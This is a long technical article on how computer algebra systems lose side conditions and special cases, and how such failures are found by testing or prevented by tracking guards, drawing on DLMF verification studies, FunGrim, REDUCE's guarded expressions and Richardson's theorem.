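Mathematica's share fell even though the October test used a newer version. Abbasi had added almost 6,000 equations between the two tests, so the effect of harder problems cannot be separated from that of changed software using the totals alone. The equations come from textbooks and reference collections, so the shares also depend on which equations those sources include.

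In the 2024 edition of these tests, Abbasi counted an equation as solved if the system returned a solution within the time limit, without checking whether the solution was correct. In April 2025, according to *Test Results*, Maple failed on 731 equations, Mathematica on 865 and SymPy on 5,753. These failures are mostly visible to the user. When a system returns a false or incomplete solution, the user does not know that anything went wrong, and the test counts the equation as solved.

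*Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests* (Abbasi, 2025) lists the editions of the tests so far, the latest full one from 2024. The 2023 edition tested eight systems on 85,963 integrals. It graded the answers of every system except MuPAD and recorded the size of each answer next to that of the best known antiderivative. But it verified antiderivatives for only three systems, Mathematica, Maple and Rubi (a rule-based integrator that runs inside Mathematica).

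Most of the integrals come from Rubi's test collection. Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* describes the reference answers as valid for all real and complex values of the variables, and asks testers to declare every variable complex if a system doesn't do so by default. Maxima, for example, assumes variables are real. Without the declaration, a system could return an answer that holds only for real numbers, such as |x| for √(x²). That answer would be correct under the system's default but would disagree with the reference.

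Even a fully verified suite would miss many dropped assumptions, because generic antiderivatives pass the differentiation test. To count these omissions, a suite would have to store each problem's special cases along with its answer and penalize systems that omit them.

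## Testing a handbook of formulas at sample points

A handbook states many of its formulas with their conditions, so it can serve as a reference for testing an algebra system, and the system can in turn expose errors in the handbook. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) checked formulas from the DLMF, NIST's online handbook, with Maple and Mathematica. The September 2021 edition they used contains 9,977 formulas in 36 chapters. A disagreement could come from an error in the handbook, a bug in the algebra system or a mistake in the comparison.

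### From a handbook page to a test

Mathematicians usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that records how a formula looks but not what it means. The DLMF's editors use special LaTeX commands that each stand for one function, which makes most of the formulas unambiguous to a program. A translator called LaCASt converts the formulas into input for Maple or Mathematica. It can read conditions that the editors attached directly to a formula, but not those that appear only in the surrounding text or a title. The attached data also omits branch cuts, the lines across which functions such as the logarithm jump.

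The program split chains such as f = g = h into separate equations and removed entries it could not test, such as approximations, which left 6,623 test cases. It also collected conditions from the definitions of the functions in each formula. For example, the DLMF defines the gamma function Γ(z), which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, by an integral that requires z to have a positive real part. The program therefore required ν + 1/2 to have a positive real part in a formula containing Γ(ν + 1/2). Such conditions can be too strict. In a formula for |Γ(iy)| with real y, the real part of iy is always zero, so the program rejected every test value.

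Each translated formula first went through a symbolic test, in which the algebra system tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. If that failed, the program evaluated both sides at ten fixed values of each general variable:

- the real numbers ±1/2, ±3/2 and ±2
- the complex numbers e^(iπ/6), e^(2iπ/3), e^(−iπ/3) and e^(−5iπ/6), which have absolute value 1 and lie one in each quarter of the complex plane

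Greiner-Petter and colleagues wanted positive, negative and complex test values, but avoided 0, ±1 and ±i, where many functions break down. For a formula with several variables, the program tried every combination, up to a limit of 300, and discarded those that violated a known condition. Three unrestricted variables have 1,000 combinations, so the limit excludes most of them. A formula passed only if its two sides differed by less than 0.001 at every combination tested.

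### What the counts measure

Mathematica confirmed 2,019 formulas by one method or the other, which is 43% of those that LaCASt could translate for it:

| Result | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Verified symbolically | 1,235 | 1,084 |
| Verified numerically | 784 | 698 |

Another 1,784 formulas failed Mathematica's numerical test, 1,097 of them at every combination of test values and 687 at only some. The test timed out on a further 655. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the formula is wrong. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to branch cuts and to conditions missing from the data attached to the formulas, which led the program to test formulas at values where they were never supposed to hold.

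The DLMF's addition rule for the inverse tangent, arctan x + arctan y = arctan((x + y)/(1 − xy)), is a correct formula that can fail in this way. At x = y = 2, an algebra system gives about 2.214 for the left side and −0.927 for the right, a difference of π. Davenport, Bradford and colleagues (2012) point out in *Program Verification in the presence of complex numbers, functions with branch cuts* that, according to a caveat in the handbook, the rule concerns all possible values of the inverse tangent together. An algebra system picks a single value, so a program that takes the formula without the caveat tests a different claim.

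A smaller check gives evidence about the causes of failure. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also ran the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already verified symbolically, and 94 failed. Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" for 74 of these and infinity for 5. Another 12 failed at values that the handbook excludes only in the surrounding text. Two exposed a fault in Mathematica, and one was a duplicate. These formulas were relatively simple, so the proportions may not carry over to the 1,784.

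Some formulas also passed for the wrong reason. One entry equates the second derivative of f with the derivative of its first derivative. Because the handbook wrote f without its argument, LaCASt treated f as a variable unrelated to x. Both sides therefore became 0, and the formula passed Mathematica's check.

In 65 of the 1,235 symbolic verifications, Mathematica reduced the difference to zero only under a condition. In 15 of these, the condition appeared in the handbook's surrounding text but was not attached to the formula. In another 20, it was a reworded version of a condition already attached to the formula. The remaining 30 conditions came from branch cuts.

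Mathematica added a condition to 65 of the 1,235 confirmations, or 5.3%. This share does not measure how often the handbook omits a condition, because at least 35 of the 65 were on the page. It also leaves out any conditions that Mathematica dropped, as it does with x/x, and some of the other 1,170 confirmations may have needed one. The only further check on those 1,170 was the numerical test at ten points.

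The 15 conditions found only in the text are a closer measure of dropped assumptions. Because of them, a program relying on the attached data would miss a stated condition in at least 1.2% of the symbolically verified formulas. The share is probably higher in the whole handbook, since this count excludes the formulas that failed.

The comparison also found real mistakes. An earlier version of the project exposed a wrong sign in a formula for a Legendre function. The same error was in the printed handbook, and the DLMF corrected it in 2017. The 2022 study found a formula whose attached data allowed ν to be complex, although it must be real. The editors had in effect dropped this assumption from the machine-readable version.

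Other sources are harder to test because their LaTeX is less precise. *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023) describes a trial on 95 formulas chosen at random from Wikipedia. LaCASt translated 27% of them correctly, compared with 9% for Mathematica's LaTeX import.

### An extra logarithm

One of the faults in Mathematica concerned the area under e^(−t)/t from t = z to infinity. The handbook writes this integral as Γ(0, z), a value of the incomplete gamma function. By default, Mathematica gave the correct answer with the condition that z is a positive real number. The test program needed a formula without a condition, so Greiner-Petter and colleagues tried switching off the option that generates conditions. Mathematica then returned

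Γ(0, z) + ln z

Switching off the conditions should not have changed the formula. Wolfram's *GenerateConditions* (1996) gives the integral of e^(ax) from 0 to infinity as an example of the option. Without conditions the user gets a result that is valid only for a limited range of a. That result is −1/a, which is right when a is negative, so restoring the condition would correct it. The answer with the extra logarithm is wrong for every positive z except 1, and a condition restricting it to z = 1 would make it useless:

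| z | Correct integral | Mathematica without conditions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.560 | −0.133 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.742 | 0.693 |

Someone who tested the formula only at z = 1, a natural number to try, would accept it. Because the study allowed a difference of up to 0.001, any z between about 0.999 and 1.001 would also have passed. The decision to avoid 1 helped here, because the error is at least 0.405 in absolute value at the three positive test values and the four complex ones.

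A user could also notice the problem without computing the integral. The integrand is positive for positive t, so the integral cannot be negative, but the formula gives a negative value at z = 0.5. The integral must also shrink as z grows, whereas ln z increases without limit.

### How many random points a test needs

Suppose a formula fails on a fraction p of the region from which a tester draws random points. One draw misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding the failure, the tester needs enough draws to bring this below 0.05:

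| Fraction p where the formula fails | Chance that ten draws miss it | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2,995 |

For small p, about 3/p draws are needed. If the formula fails only at isolated values in a continuous region, p is zero and no number of draws is enough.

An identity studied by William Kahan, whose constants of integration appeared earlier, has a small region of failure. It arises in calculations of fluid flow through a slotted strip:

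2 arccosh(1 + 2z/3) − arccosh((5z + 12)/(3(z + 4))) = 2 arccosh(2(z + 3)√((z + 3)/(27(z + 4))))

Here arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Davenport and colleagues describe the identity as correct except in a teardrop-shaped region where the real part of z runs from −4.5 to −3. At z = −3.5, for example, the left side is about −0.383 + 3.142i and the right side is about 0.383 − 3.142i.

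Integrating their formula for the boundary gives the teardrop an area of 3√3/4, or about 1.3. If a tester draws points from the square in which the real and imaginary parts both run from −5 to 5, p is about 1.3%. Ten draws miss the teardrop 88% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 230 draws. The ten points in the handbook study would always miss it, because they all lie within 2 of the origin. The probability formula does not apply to fixed points, and repeating the test at the same points gives no new information.

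The fraction p also depends on the range from which the tester draws points. Wolfram's *When do I use GenerateConditions and Assumptions with Integrate or Sum?* gives the example of the infinite sum 1 + x + x² + …, for which Mathematica returns 1/(1 − x) by default. The formula is correct only when x is between −1 and 1. If the tester draws only from that interval, p is zero and the formula always passes. If the tester draws from the interval between −2 and 2, p is one half and five draws are usually enough to expose the error.

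More points do not help if the sampled region excludes the failures. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, Desmond (2026) looked for duplicates in large collections of formulas by evaluating them at 60 random points, with x between 0.2 and 5 and the parameters between 0.5 and 3. He argued that two distinct analytic functions agree only at isolated points, so random draws will almost certainly tell them apart. He estimated the chance of confusing a given pair as below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, but noted that this is not a worst-case guarantee for any particular set of points.

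That argument does not cover functions such as √(x²). The rule √(x²) = x passes at all 60 points because none of them is negative. These points suited Desmond's purpose because he was comparing formulas on a positive domain and gave Mathematica the matching assumption. But the false rule would also pass if the same test were used to check that an identity holds for all real numbers.

### Sampling within the stated conditions

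Each entry in FunGrim, Johansson's online collection of formulas, states the values for which its formula should hold. Johansson's test draws random values that satisfy these conditions and checks the formula at each one. If the formula fails, either it is wrong or its conditions are too weak. Johansson (2020), in *FunGrim*, demonstrates this with √(x²) = x, stated for all real x. The formula passes at 0, 1/2, √2, π and 1 before it fails at −1/2.

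The first run found errors in 24 of 2,618 entries. Four formulas were mathematically wrong, six had incorrect conditions, and the other 14 had faulty data or were entered incorrectly. One of the six incorrect conditions was for the Lambert function W₀, which reverses multiplying a number by its own exponential. The entry stated W₀(x ln x) = ln x for every x from −1/e upward, but the correct range starts at +1/e, about 0.368. At x = 0.1 the right side is about −2.30, whereas W₀ is never below −1. Sign errors in a range are easy to overlook, but here the extra minus sign enlarged the range enough for random values to expose the mistake.

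After Johansson improved the program, it found a similar number of further errors. He considers an error rate near 5%, counting all kinds of error, plausible for formulas he enters by hand without testing.

The program counts a result as a pass if it cannot decide whether the formula holds, so a pass does not always confirm the formula. About a quarter of the entries were not effectively testable. Random sampling also does not reveal unnecessarily strict conditions, because it tests only points that satisfy them.

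### Why random tests miss special values

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that a random test mistakes a nonzero polynomial for zero. In the version given in *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026), a tester chooses a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. A polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero then equals zero at the chosen values with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. The degree is the largest total power in any term, so x²y has degree 3.

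The one-variable case follows because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. A polynomial in more variables can have infinitely many zeros, such as xy, which is zero everywhere on both axes. *Schwartz-Zippel for multilinear polynomials mod N* (2022) therefore also states the lemma as a count, where at most d·|S|^(m−1) of the |S|^m possible choices for m variables give zero.

A proof for two variables starts by grouping the terms by powers of y. Let c(x) be the coefficient of the highest power, yᵏ. The degree of c is at most d − k, so a random x makes c(x) zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If c(x) is not zero, what remains is a polynomial of degree k in y, and a random y makes it zero with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Bishnoi, Clark and colleagues (2015) use the same kind of induction in *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* to prove a more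 general result. They note that Zippel's original theorem and the earlier one by DeMillo and Lipton differed slightly from today's form of the lemma.

The lemma implies that random tests are good at detecting false polynomial identities. In the common mistake (x + y)² = x² + y², the two sides differ by 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are random integers from 0 to 999, one test misses the mistake with probability at most 2/1,000, and three independent tests all miss it with probability at most 8 in a billion.

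By the same bound, random tests rarely find exceptional values. The generic formula for the three-parameter integral discussed earlier fails when the degree-3 polynomial λσ(λ + σ) is zero. If a tester draws σ and λ from a set S of a million integers, the probability of hitting one of these cases is at most 3 in a million. Enlarging S makes the test more likely to catch a false identity but less likely to hit a missing special case.

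By contrast, exceptional pairs are common in a small set of simple values. If σ and λ each range over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then 13 of the 25 pairs are exceptional. The handbook study avoided 0 and ±1, which also excluded many of the values most likely to expose a dropped assumption. Its ten points do not include n = −1, so they would not reveal the missing case in the textbook formula for the integral of xⁿ.

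The lemma does not apply directly to square roots, logarithms or most of the other functions in the handbook. For example, √(x²) − x is zero for every x ≥ 0 and nonzero for every x < 0, which is impossible for a polynomial in one variable.

### Choosing critical values

Functions with several parameters can have exceptional values that are hard to guess. Johansson gives an example in which Mathematica appears to prove that e = 2. The hypergeometric function ₁F₁(a, b, x) is the series

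1 + (a/b)x + (a(a + 1)/(b(b + 1)))x²/2 + …

If a = b, the fractions normally cancel and the series becomes eˣ. If a = −1, the series stops after two terms and equals 1 − x/b. At a = b = −1 and x = 1, the first rule gives e and the second gives 2. In both Mathematica and SymPy, the answer depends on the order in which the user substitutes the values.

The rules conflict only when a and b are the same negative integer or both zero, and two random real numbers will almost never meet that condition. A grid of simple values is much more likely to include such a pair. The handbook study tests every combination of values from a grid that contains −2, so it tests a = b = −2. At that point the rules give about 2.718 and 2.5, a difference large enough to fail the test.

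The study did hit an exceptional value in another formula, an integral of a Bessel function. Mathematica's expression for the difference between the two sides contained a term that becomes infinity divided by infinity when the parameter ν is 3/2. Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" for the exact fraction 3/2 and 0.398942 for the decimal 1.5, which is what remains if that term counts as zero. Taking a limit gave the correct difference, 0, so the handbook formula was right at this value and the generic expression that Mathematica had derived from it failed.

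This example suggests another possible explanation for the 74 "Indeterminate" results among the symbolically verified formulas. Greiner-Petter and colleagues treated them as signs that the test values were invalid. That will often be true, but a generic result can also be undefined at a special value where a correct answer exists. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to take a limit or substitute the value before simplifying.

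Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that future tests use critical values chosen for each function, including values near branch cuts. They concede that testing a few points can never give enough confidence to verify a formula, because wrong equations may pass every test. They also suggest using numerical methods that guarantee their results over a range, such as interval versions of Newton's method.

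### One point in each region

For identities that can fail only because of branch cuts, a tester can choose points systematically. *Understanding Branch Cuts of Expressions* (England, Bradford and colleagues, 2013) describes software that finds the curves where an expression may jump. A second program can then divide the complex plane along these curves, so that within each region the identity is either true everywhere or false everywhere. One sample point per region is enough to tell which, however small the region is. For Kahan's identity, this method would put a point inside the teardrop.

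The method relies on the identity being correct apart from the choice of branch. It would be unsafe for Γ(0, z) + ln z, where a test at z = 1 would pass even though the formula is wrong on both sides of that point.

The software may also list curves where the expression does not jump. For log(z + 1) − log(z − 1), it lists the whole real axis below 1, but below −1 the two jumps cancel. The only harm from extra curves is that they add regions to test, but the number of regions can be large. Davenport and colleagues found that Maple 16 divided the plane into 409 pieces for Kahan's identity, when 13 might have been enough, and they did not yet have a fully automatic version for this example. The worst-case amount of computation grows doubly exponentially with the number of real variables, and each complex variable counts as two.

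### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that contains it. Adding the ranges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, for example, gives the range from 4 to 6. A program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range still contains the true value despite rounding errors. For z between 2 and 3, the error ln z in Mathematica's integral lies between about 0.693 and 1.099. Since this range does not contain zero, a single calculation proves the formula wrong at every point from 2 to 3.

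Two papers from September 2026 use such methods in proofs. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* uses intervals to prove inequalities over whole regions, because a numerical grid checks only its own points. Its program allows a division only if the denominator's range excludes zero. The same rule would stop a calculation with the generic three-parameter formula whenever the range of σ included zero, even if no tester had thought to check σ = 0.

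*Boyd's conductor-11 Mahler measure conjecture* (2026) uses ball arithmetic, which stores a number as a midpoint with a guaranteed maximum error. A script checks constants calculated by hand, where a wrong sign or branch would change the value by 2, far more than the permitted error. Where a quantity crosses the branch cut of the square root, the script divides the path into pieces and checks that the chosen form of the root does not jump on any piece.

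Interval methods are better at disproving an identity than at proving one. If the ranges computed for the two sides do not overlap, the sides are different. Overlapping ranges do not prove equality, because unequal numbers that are very close can have them too. Johansson notes that his program can confirm equality only if it finds an algebraic or symbolic simplification. For most of the FunGrim entries it could test, it found none and could only check that the two sides were consistent.

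## Systems that carry conditions along with the answer

Assumption tracking records each side condition at the step that needs it and returns it with the answer, whereas testing at sample points is done after the calculation to find dropped assumptions. Tracking matters most when a parameter has disappeared from the output, as can happen in row reduction, the usual method for solving linear equations by hand.

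Row reduction simplifies a matrix by swapping rows, dividing a row by a number, and subtracting a multiple of one row from another. The number of nonzero rows left at the end is the rank, which counts the independent equations. Take the matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, a), which holds the coefficients of

ax + y = 0
x + ay = 0

The generic answer is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This implies that the rank is 2 and that x = y = 0 is the only solution. But if a = 1, both equations become x + y = 0, so the rank is 1 and x = 5, y = −5 is also a solution. If a = −1, the rank is 1 and any x and y with x = y are a solution.

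The identity matrix doesn't contain a, so nobody can recover the condition from it, whereas the generic formula for the forced oscillator had a denominator that a careful reader could examine. Taking a limit, which worked for some integrals with the help of Kahan's constants, fails here because the reduced matrix is the identity for every a close to 1 except 1 itself, where it changes abruptly.

*Teaching Linear Algebra with and to Computers*, by Jeffrey and Corless, describes how students at the University of Western Ontario lost a condition when looking for the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (−2, 7). Eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which the matrix loses rank when λ is subtracted from both diagonal entries. The students typed in the matrix with λ already subtracted, asked for its reduced form and got the identity matrix. That answer holds only if λ² − 8λ + 13 is not zero,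 and the roots of this polynomial are the eigenvalues the students wanted.

### Row reduction with guards

A guard is a condition under which a step or a result is valid. With guards, the reduction of the matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, a) goes as follows:

1. Divide the first row by a, which gives (1, 1/a). Record the guard a ≠ 0.
2. Subtract the first row from the second, which gives (0, (a² − 1)/a).
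3. Divide the second row by (a² − 1)/a, which gives (0, 1). Record the guard a² ≠ 1.
4. Subtract 1/a times the second row from the first, which gives (1, 0).

A system could stop here and return the identity matrix with its two guards. A comprehensive result must also cover the cases where each guard fails. If a² = 1, the second row is zero after step 2, and the reduction ends there. If a = 0, swapping the two original rows gives the identity.

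| Guards | Reduced rows | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| a ≠ 0 and a² ≠ 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| a ≠ 0 and a² = 1 | (1, 1/a), (0, 0) | 1 |
| a = 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |

The list is correct but longer than it needs to be. Step 1 doesn't apply when a = 0, but the answer is still the identity, so the two identity cases can be merged. If a² = 1, then a ≠ 0 and 1/a = a, so the other case also simplifies. The result is the identity if a² ≠ 1, and rows (1, a) and (0, 0) if a² = 1.

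A better choice of divisor avoids the unnecessary guard. *A Logic Based Approach to Finding Real Singularities* (Seiler, Seiß and Sturm, 2020) gives an algorithm that first looks for an entry it can prove to be nonzero, and splits into cases only if it finds none. Here it could start with the entry 1, which needs no guard, and would then only have to check whether 1 − a² is zero. The paper also proves that every parameter value satisfies the guards of exactly one case.

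### How the number of cases grows

Each guard either holds or fails, so k independent guards can produce 2ᵏ cases. A matrix with k different parameters on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere reaches this number, because each parameter can be zero or nonzero and every combination has a different reduced form. Simplifying the guards therefore can't merge any of the cases. Ten parameters give 1,024 cases, and twenty give 1,048,576.

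Guards on the same parameter usually depend on each other, which keeps the number of cases down. In the example above, a = 0 and a² = 1 can't both be true, so two guards led to three cases before merging and two afterward. *On Parametric Linear System Solving* (Corless, Giesbrecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that exploits this dependence. An older method considers every minor of the matrix, meaning the determinant of any square block formed by choosing some rows and columns. A 10 × 10 matrix has 184,756 minors, counting the empty block. The new method handles up to three parameters, and its number of cases grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix and the degrees of its entries, though still exponentially with the number of parameters.

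### Conditions supplied by the user

In several systems, the user states the conditions and the software applies them. Weibel and Gonnet (1992) presented such a design in *An Assume Facility for CAS, with a Sample Implementation for Maple*. Maple keeps a table of each variable's properties. In an example from *Advice*, a page in an old collection of Maple tips, the user declares that x is an integer and then that x is positive. Maple combines the two properties and stores "integer, from 1 to infinity".

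The table lists the user's assumptions but not those Maple made while calculating. If the user declares nothing about a, the table won't show that Maple divided by a² − 1. Users may also find it hard to know what to declare. Davenport points out that declaring a and b real isn't enough to justify ln a + ln b = ln(ab), since their logarithms may still be complex. In a longer calculation, it can be very difficult to work out which assumptions on the inputs would keep every intermediate result real.

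Where the software stores an assumption also matters. Maple renames x to x~ when the user makes an assumption about it, and a further assumption creates a new x~. Expressions made earlier keep the old one, and Israel's *Advice* (1997) explains how to link the two by hand. SymPy attaches assumptions to a symbol when the user creates it, so a positive x and an unrestricted x are different symbols. Mathematica keeps assumptions in a separate list that its functions use. Wolfram Research's *Assumptions* (1996) shows that nested Assuming commands combine their conditions. With x ≥ 0 from the outer command and y < 0 from the inner one, √(x²y²) simplifies to −xy. If the user instead sets the list directly to y < 0 inside the outer command, that condition replaces x ≥ 0.

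### Conditions supplied by the system

A proviso is a condition that the system adds to a generic answer. Corless and Jeffrey proposed provisos in 1992, after trying several algebra systems on expressions with special cases. They thought computing every case would be ideal but not feasible, and suggested that a system ignore the special cases and show its assumptions on request. For the matrix above, the output would be the identity, provided that a² ≠ 1.

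Jeffrey and Corless also describe a way to keep the condition without a separate message. A system can return the matrix as a product of simpler matrices, which they call Turing factors after a 1948 paper by Alan Turing. One factor is the reduced form. Another, the diagonal matrix D, holds the quantities that row reduction would have divided by. For the matrix with rows (a, 1) and (1, a), swapping the rows first puts 1 and 1 − a² on the diagonal of D. The user then checks the values that make a diagonal entry zero, here a = 1 and a = −1.

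Mathematica's ConditionalExpression pairs a formula with a condition, and the result is undefined where the condition is false. For instance, Mathematica can return an integral with the parameter range for which it converges. The user learns where the formula holds, but not what to use elsewhere. SymPy's Piecewise can also give a formula for each of the other cases, as it does for n = −1 in the integral of xⁿ.

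For logarithms, a system can put the exception into the formula itself. Corless and Jeffrey's unwinding number K(z) is an integer that counts how many multiples of 2πi separate z from the standard logarithm of eᶻ. Davenport gives the corrected rule as

ln(ab) = ln a + ln b − 2πi·K(ln a + ln b)

At a = b = −1, where the usual rule fails, K is 1 and the last term removes the extra 2πi. When both logarithms are real, K is 0 and the usual rule holds. Davenport objects that calculus textbooks don't cover unwinding numbers, so a system would have to translate them into something most users understand.

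### Guarded expressions

In *Guarded Expressions in Practice*, Dolzmann and Sturm (1997) disputed the view that computing all the cases was infeasible. They describe their program, an add-on for the algebra system REDUCE, in *GUARDIAN*, a chapter of the REDUCE manual. A guarded expression is a list of formulas, each with a guard, which is the condition under which that formula holds. Every operation has a scheme that supplies the guards. Division by x adds x ≠ 0, a square root of x adds x ≥ 0 (the program works with real numbers), and |x| splits into x for x ≥ 0 and −x for x < 0.

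These schemes can show that an input is meaningless. For (√x + √(−x))/x, the guards require x ≥ 0, −x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 0. No real number satisfies all three, so the program replaces them with "false".

When an operation has several arguments, the program combines every case of one with every case of the others and then simplifies. For the smaller of x and |x|, this first produces seven cases:

- The original expression, kept as the generic case, has no restriction.
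- Four cases give x, under various guards.
- One case gives |x|, if |x| ≤ x.
- One case gives −x, if x is negative and −x ≤ x, which is impossible.

The four guards for x together cover every real number, so the program merges them and deletes the other two special cases, leaving x as the answer. The guards improve the simplification here, because REDUCE alone would have left the expression unchanged.

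The user can choose to see all the cases, only the generic formula with its guard, or only the formula that REDUCE would normally print. Whichever they choose, the program keeps calculating with the full list, so a short output doesn't discard a condition that a later step may need.

### Comprehensive Gröbner systems

Weispfenning's comprehensive Gröbner systems, from 1992, are the counterpart of guarded row reduction for polynomial equations. A Gröbner basis is a list of polynomials with the same solutions as the original equations, but in a form that makes the solutions easier to find. For linear equations, computing one amounts to row reduction. If the equations contain parameters, a list that is a Gröbner basis for almost all parameter values may not be one at special values. A comprehensive Gröbner system divides the possible parameter values into finitely many sets and gives a basis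 for each.

Substituting y = ax into xy = 1, where a is the parameter, gives ax² = 1. If a ≠ 0, dividing by a gives a basis that corresponds to y = ax and x² = 1/a, and there are two complex solutions. If a = 0, the substitution gives 0 = 1, so the basis is the single polynomial 1 and the equations have no solution. A generic calculation would return only the first basis.

The guards in these systems are conditions that certain polynomials in the parameters are zero or nonzero. They can express exceptional values such as a = 0, but not a requirement such as a > 0. Seiler and colleagues combined their row reduction with methods for real numbers so that they could treat real equations with inequalities, which matter in biology and chemistry.

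### How tracking fails

A tracking system can attach only the guards that its rules supply. REDUCE has a built-in rule that the sign of |x| is 1, but at x = 0 the sign is 0. Dolzmann and Sturm's program splits the expression into its cases correctly, but REDUCE also applies its own rule to the generic formula. The result therefore gives both 1, with no restriction, and 0, under the guard x = 0. Dolzmann and Sturm say their technique can't prevent this.

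Maxima also has unstated assumptions. Macrakis (2006), in *Is there a name for the way Maxima does algebra?*, wrote that it has many wired in, with no documentation of how they relate to basic axioms. He called the global settings that control some of them "a very blunt instrument".

Guards are especially hard to add to integration afterward. For the integral of xᵃ, a guarding scheme would have to produce the case a = −1 and its answer, ln x. Dolzmann and Sturm concluded that such a scheme would need as much knowledge as the integrator itself, so developers would have to change the integrator.

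A command may also fail to use a condition that the system has recorded. In another example from *Advice*, the user specified that x was positive, and Maple then simplified √(x²) to x. But when asked to solve x⁴ + 2x = 20, Maple returned every solution, including the complex ones, because solve did not use the assumption.

Users can also switch conditions off. In Mathematica, doing so both hid the condition and changed the answer, since the integral of e^(−t)/t then included an extra logarithm. Dolzmann and Sturm's display settings are safer because they affect only what the user sees.

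Finally, the system may be unable to tell whether a condition holds. In an example from the Maxima manual, the user states that a > b and asks whether f(a) > f(b). Maxima returns "unknown" until the user declares f an increasing function. Maple returns FAIL in such cases. According to Maplesoft's *Advanced Math*, a page on the 2020 version, Maple formerly returned "true" when asked whether √x is real for every integer x, although √(−1) is not real. The 2020 version returned FAIL.

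Some systems ask the user whether a condition holds. Davenport recalls that Macsyma was notorious for asking whether a very large expression was positive, negative or zero, which a user could hardly be expected to know. In *properties & assume equal*, Fateman (2012) said he knew no clean way to check stored facts in Maxima that would be efficient "or even guaranteed to terminate".

### Richardson's theorem

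Even with unlimited computing time, a system could not decide every condition. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can determine, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all real x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, and applying the exponential, sine and absolute value functions, which may be nested.

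A simplified version of the proof starts from a problem about whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial P with integer coefficients, whether P = 0 has a solution in integers. (Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. Richardson used an earlier result about equations with variable exponents, which is why his list includes exponentials and ln 2.)

The sine function makes it possible to pick out integers among the real numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. Written for two variables, the expression

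P(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)

is zero exactly at the integer solutions of P = 0. Multiplying its terms by suitable factors gives an expression F that is still zero at any integer solution but is at least 1 everywhere if there is none. Now consider

|F − 1| − (F − 1)

This equals zero wherever F is at least 1 and is positive wherever F is less than 1, so it is zero everywhere exactly when P = 0 has no integer solution. An algorithm that could always recognise zero could therefore always decide whether such an equation has an integer solution, which no algorithm can do. A further step, again using sines, replaces the several variables with one.

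The theorem rules out a method that works for all these expressions, but many of them, including some whole classes, are easy to decide. A program can test whether a polynomial is identically zero by expanding it and checking that all the terms cancel. Other algorithms can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, such as the guards in the row-reduction example, although they can be slow. Dolzmann and Sturm use such an algorithm to find guards that are always true or always false, but they don't apply it to guards that contain functions such as square roots.

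The theorem also doesn't prevent a system from recording a condition it can't decide. The system can divide by an expression E, attach the guard E ≠ 0 and pursue the case E = 0 separately. Seiler and colleagues prove that their algorithm is correct even when the part that reasons about guards is very weak, as long as that part never draws a false conclusion and recognises a condition already on its list. Weak reasoning may leave impossible cases in the output, which makes the answer longer but still correct.

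### The case for generic defaults

Designers can defend returning only the generic answer on grounds of length. Symbolic answers can be too long to use even without special cases, and listing the cases makes them longer still. Corless and colleagues recall in the 2025 paper that one of the first things users asked algebra systems for was the inverse of a matrix of symbols, and that the length of the answer usually disappointed them if the matrix had more than three rows. The determinant in that answer has 120 terms for a 5 × 5 matrix and 3,628,800 for a 10 × 10 one. In *Exploring SymPy*, an essay about algebra systems, a user asks what anyone would do with "several pages of symbolic gibberish". The same user also complains about how many special cases SymPy reportedly gets wrong and says that they should be a priority.

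Dolzmann and Sturm replied that simplification keeps the number of cases manageable in practice. They reported that one of their examples took 119 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation. This supports their claim for the short expressions that people type in, but is weak evidence about long automatic calculations. Simplification also can't reduce the number of cases for the diagonal matrix of k parameters, because all 2ᵏ cases have different answers.

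But the designers' argument is about computing every case, which a proviso doesn't require. A calculation with k guarded divisions needs at most k conditions for its generic answer, so twenty divisions need at most twenty conditions, even though they can produce up to about a million cases. Some of these conditions may be long or redundant, but a system that can't simplify them can still store them and show them on request. The user wouldn't learn what happens at the exceptional values, but would know which values to try separately.

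Full case splitting remains uncommon. Seiler and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had studied row reduction with parameters for more than thirty years, yet few algebra systems offered it. They suggested that this may be because controlling the number of cases requires logical reasoning. The students in Western Ontario could have managed without full case splitting, since a proviso would have given them the polynomial λ² − 8λ + 13.

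## Language models that compute with algebra systems

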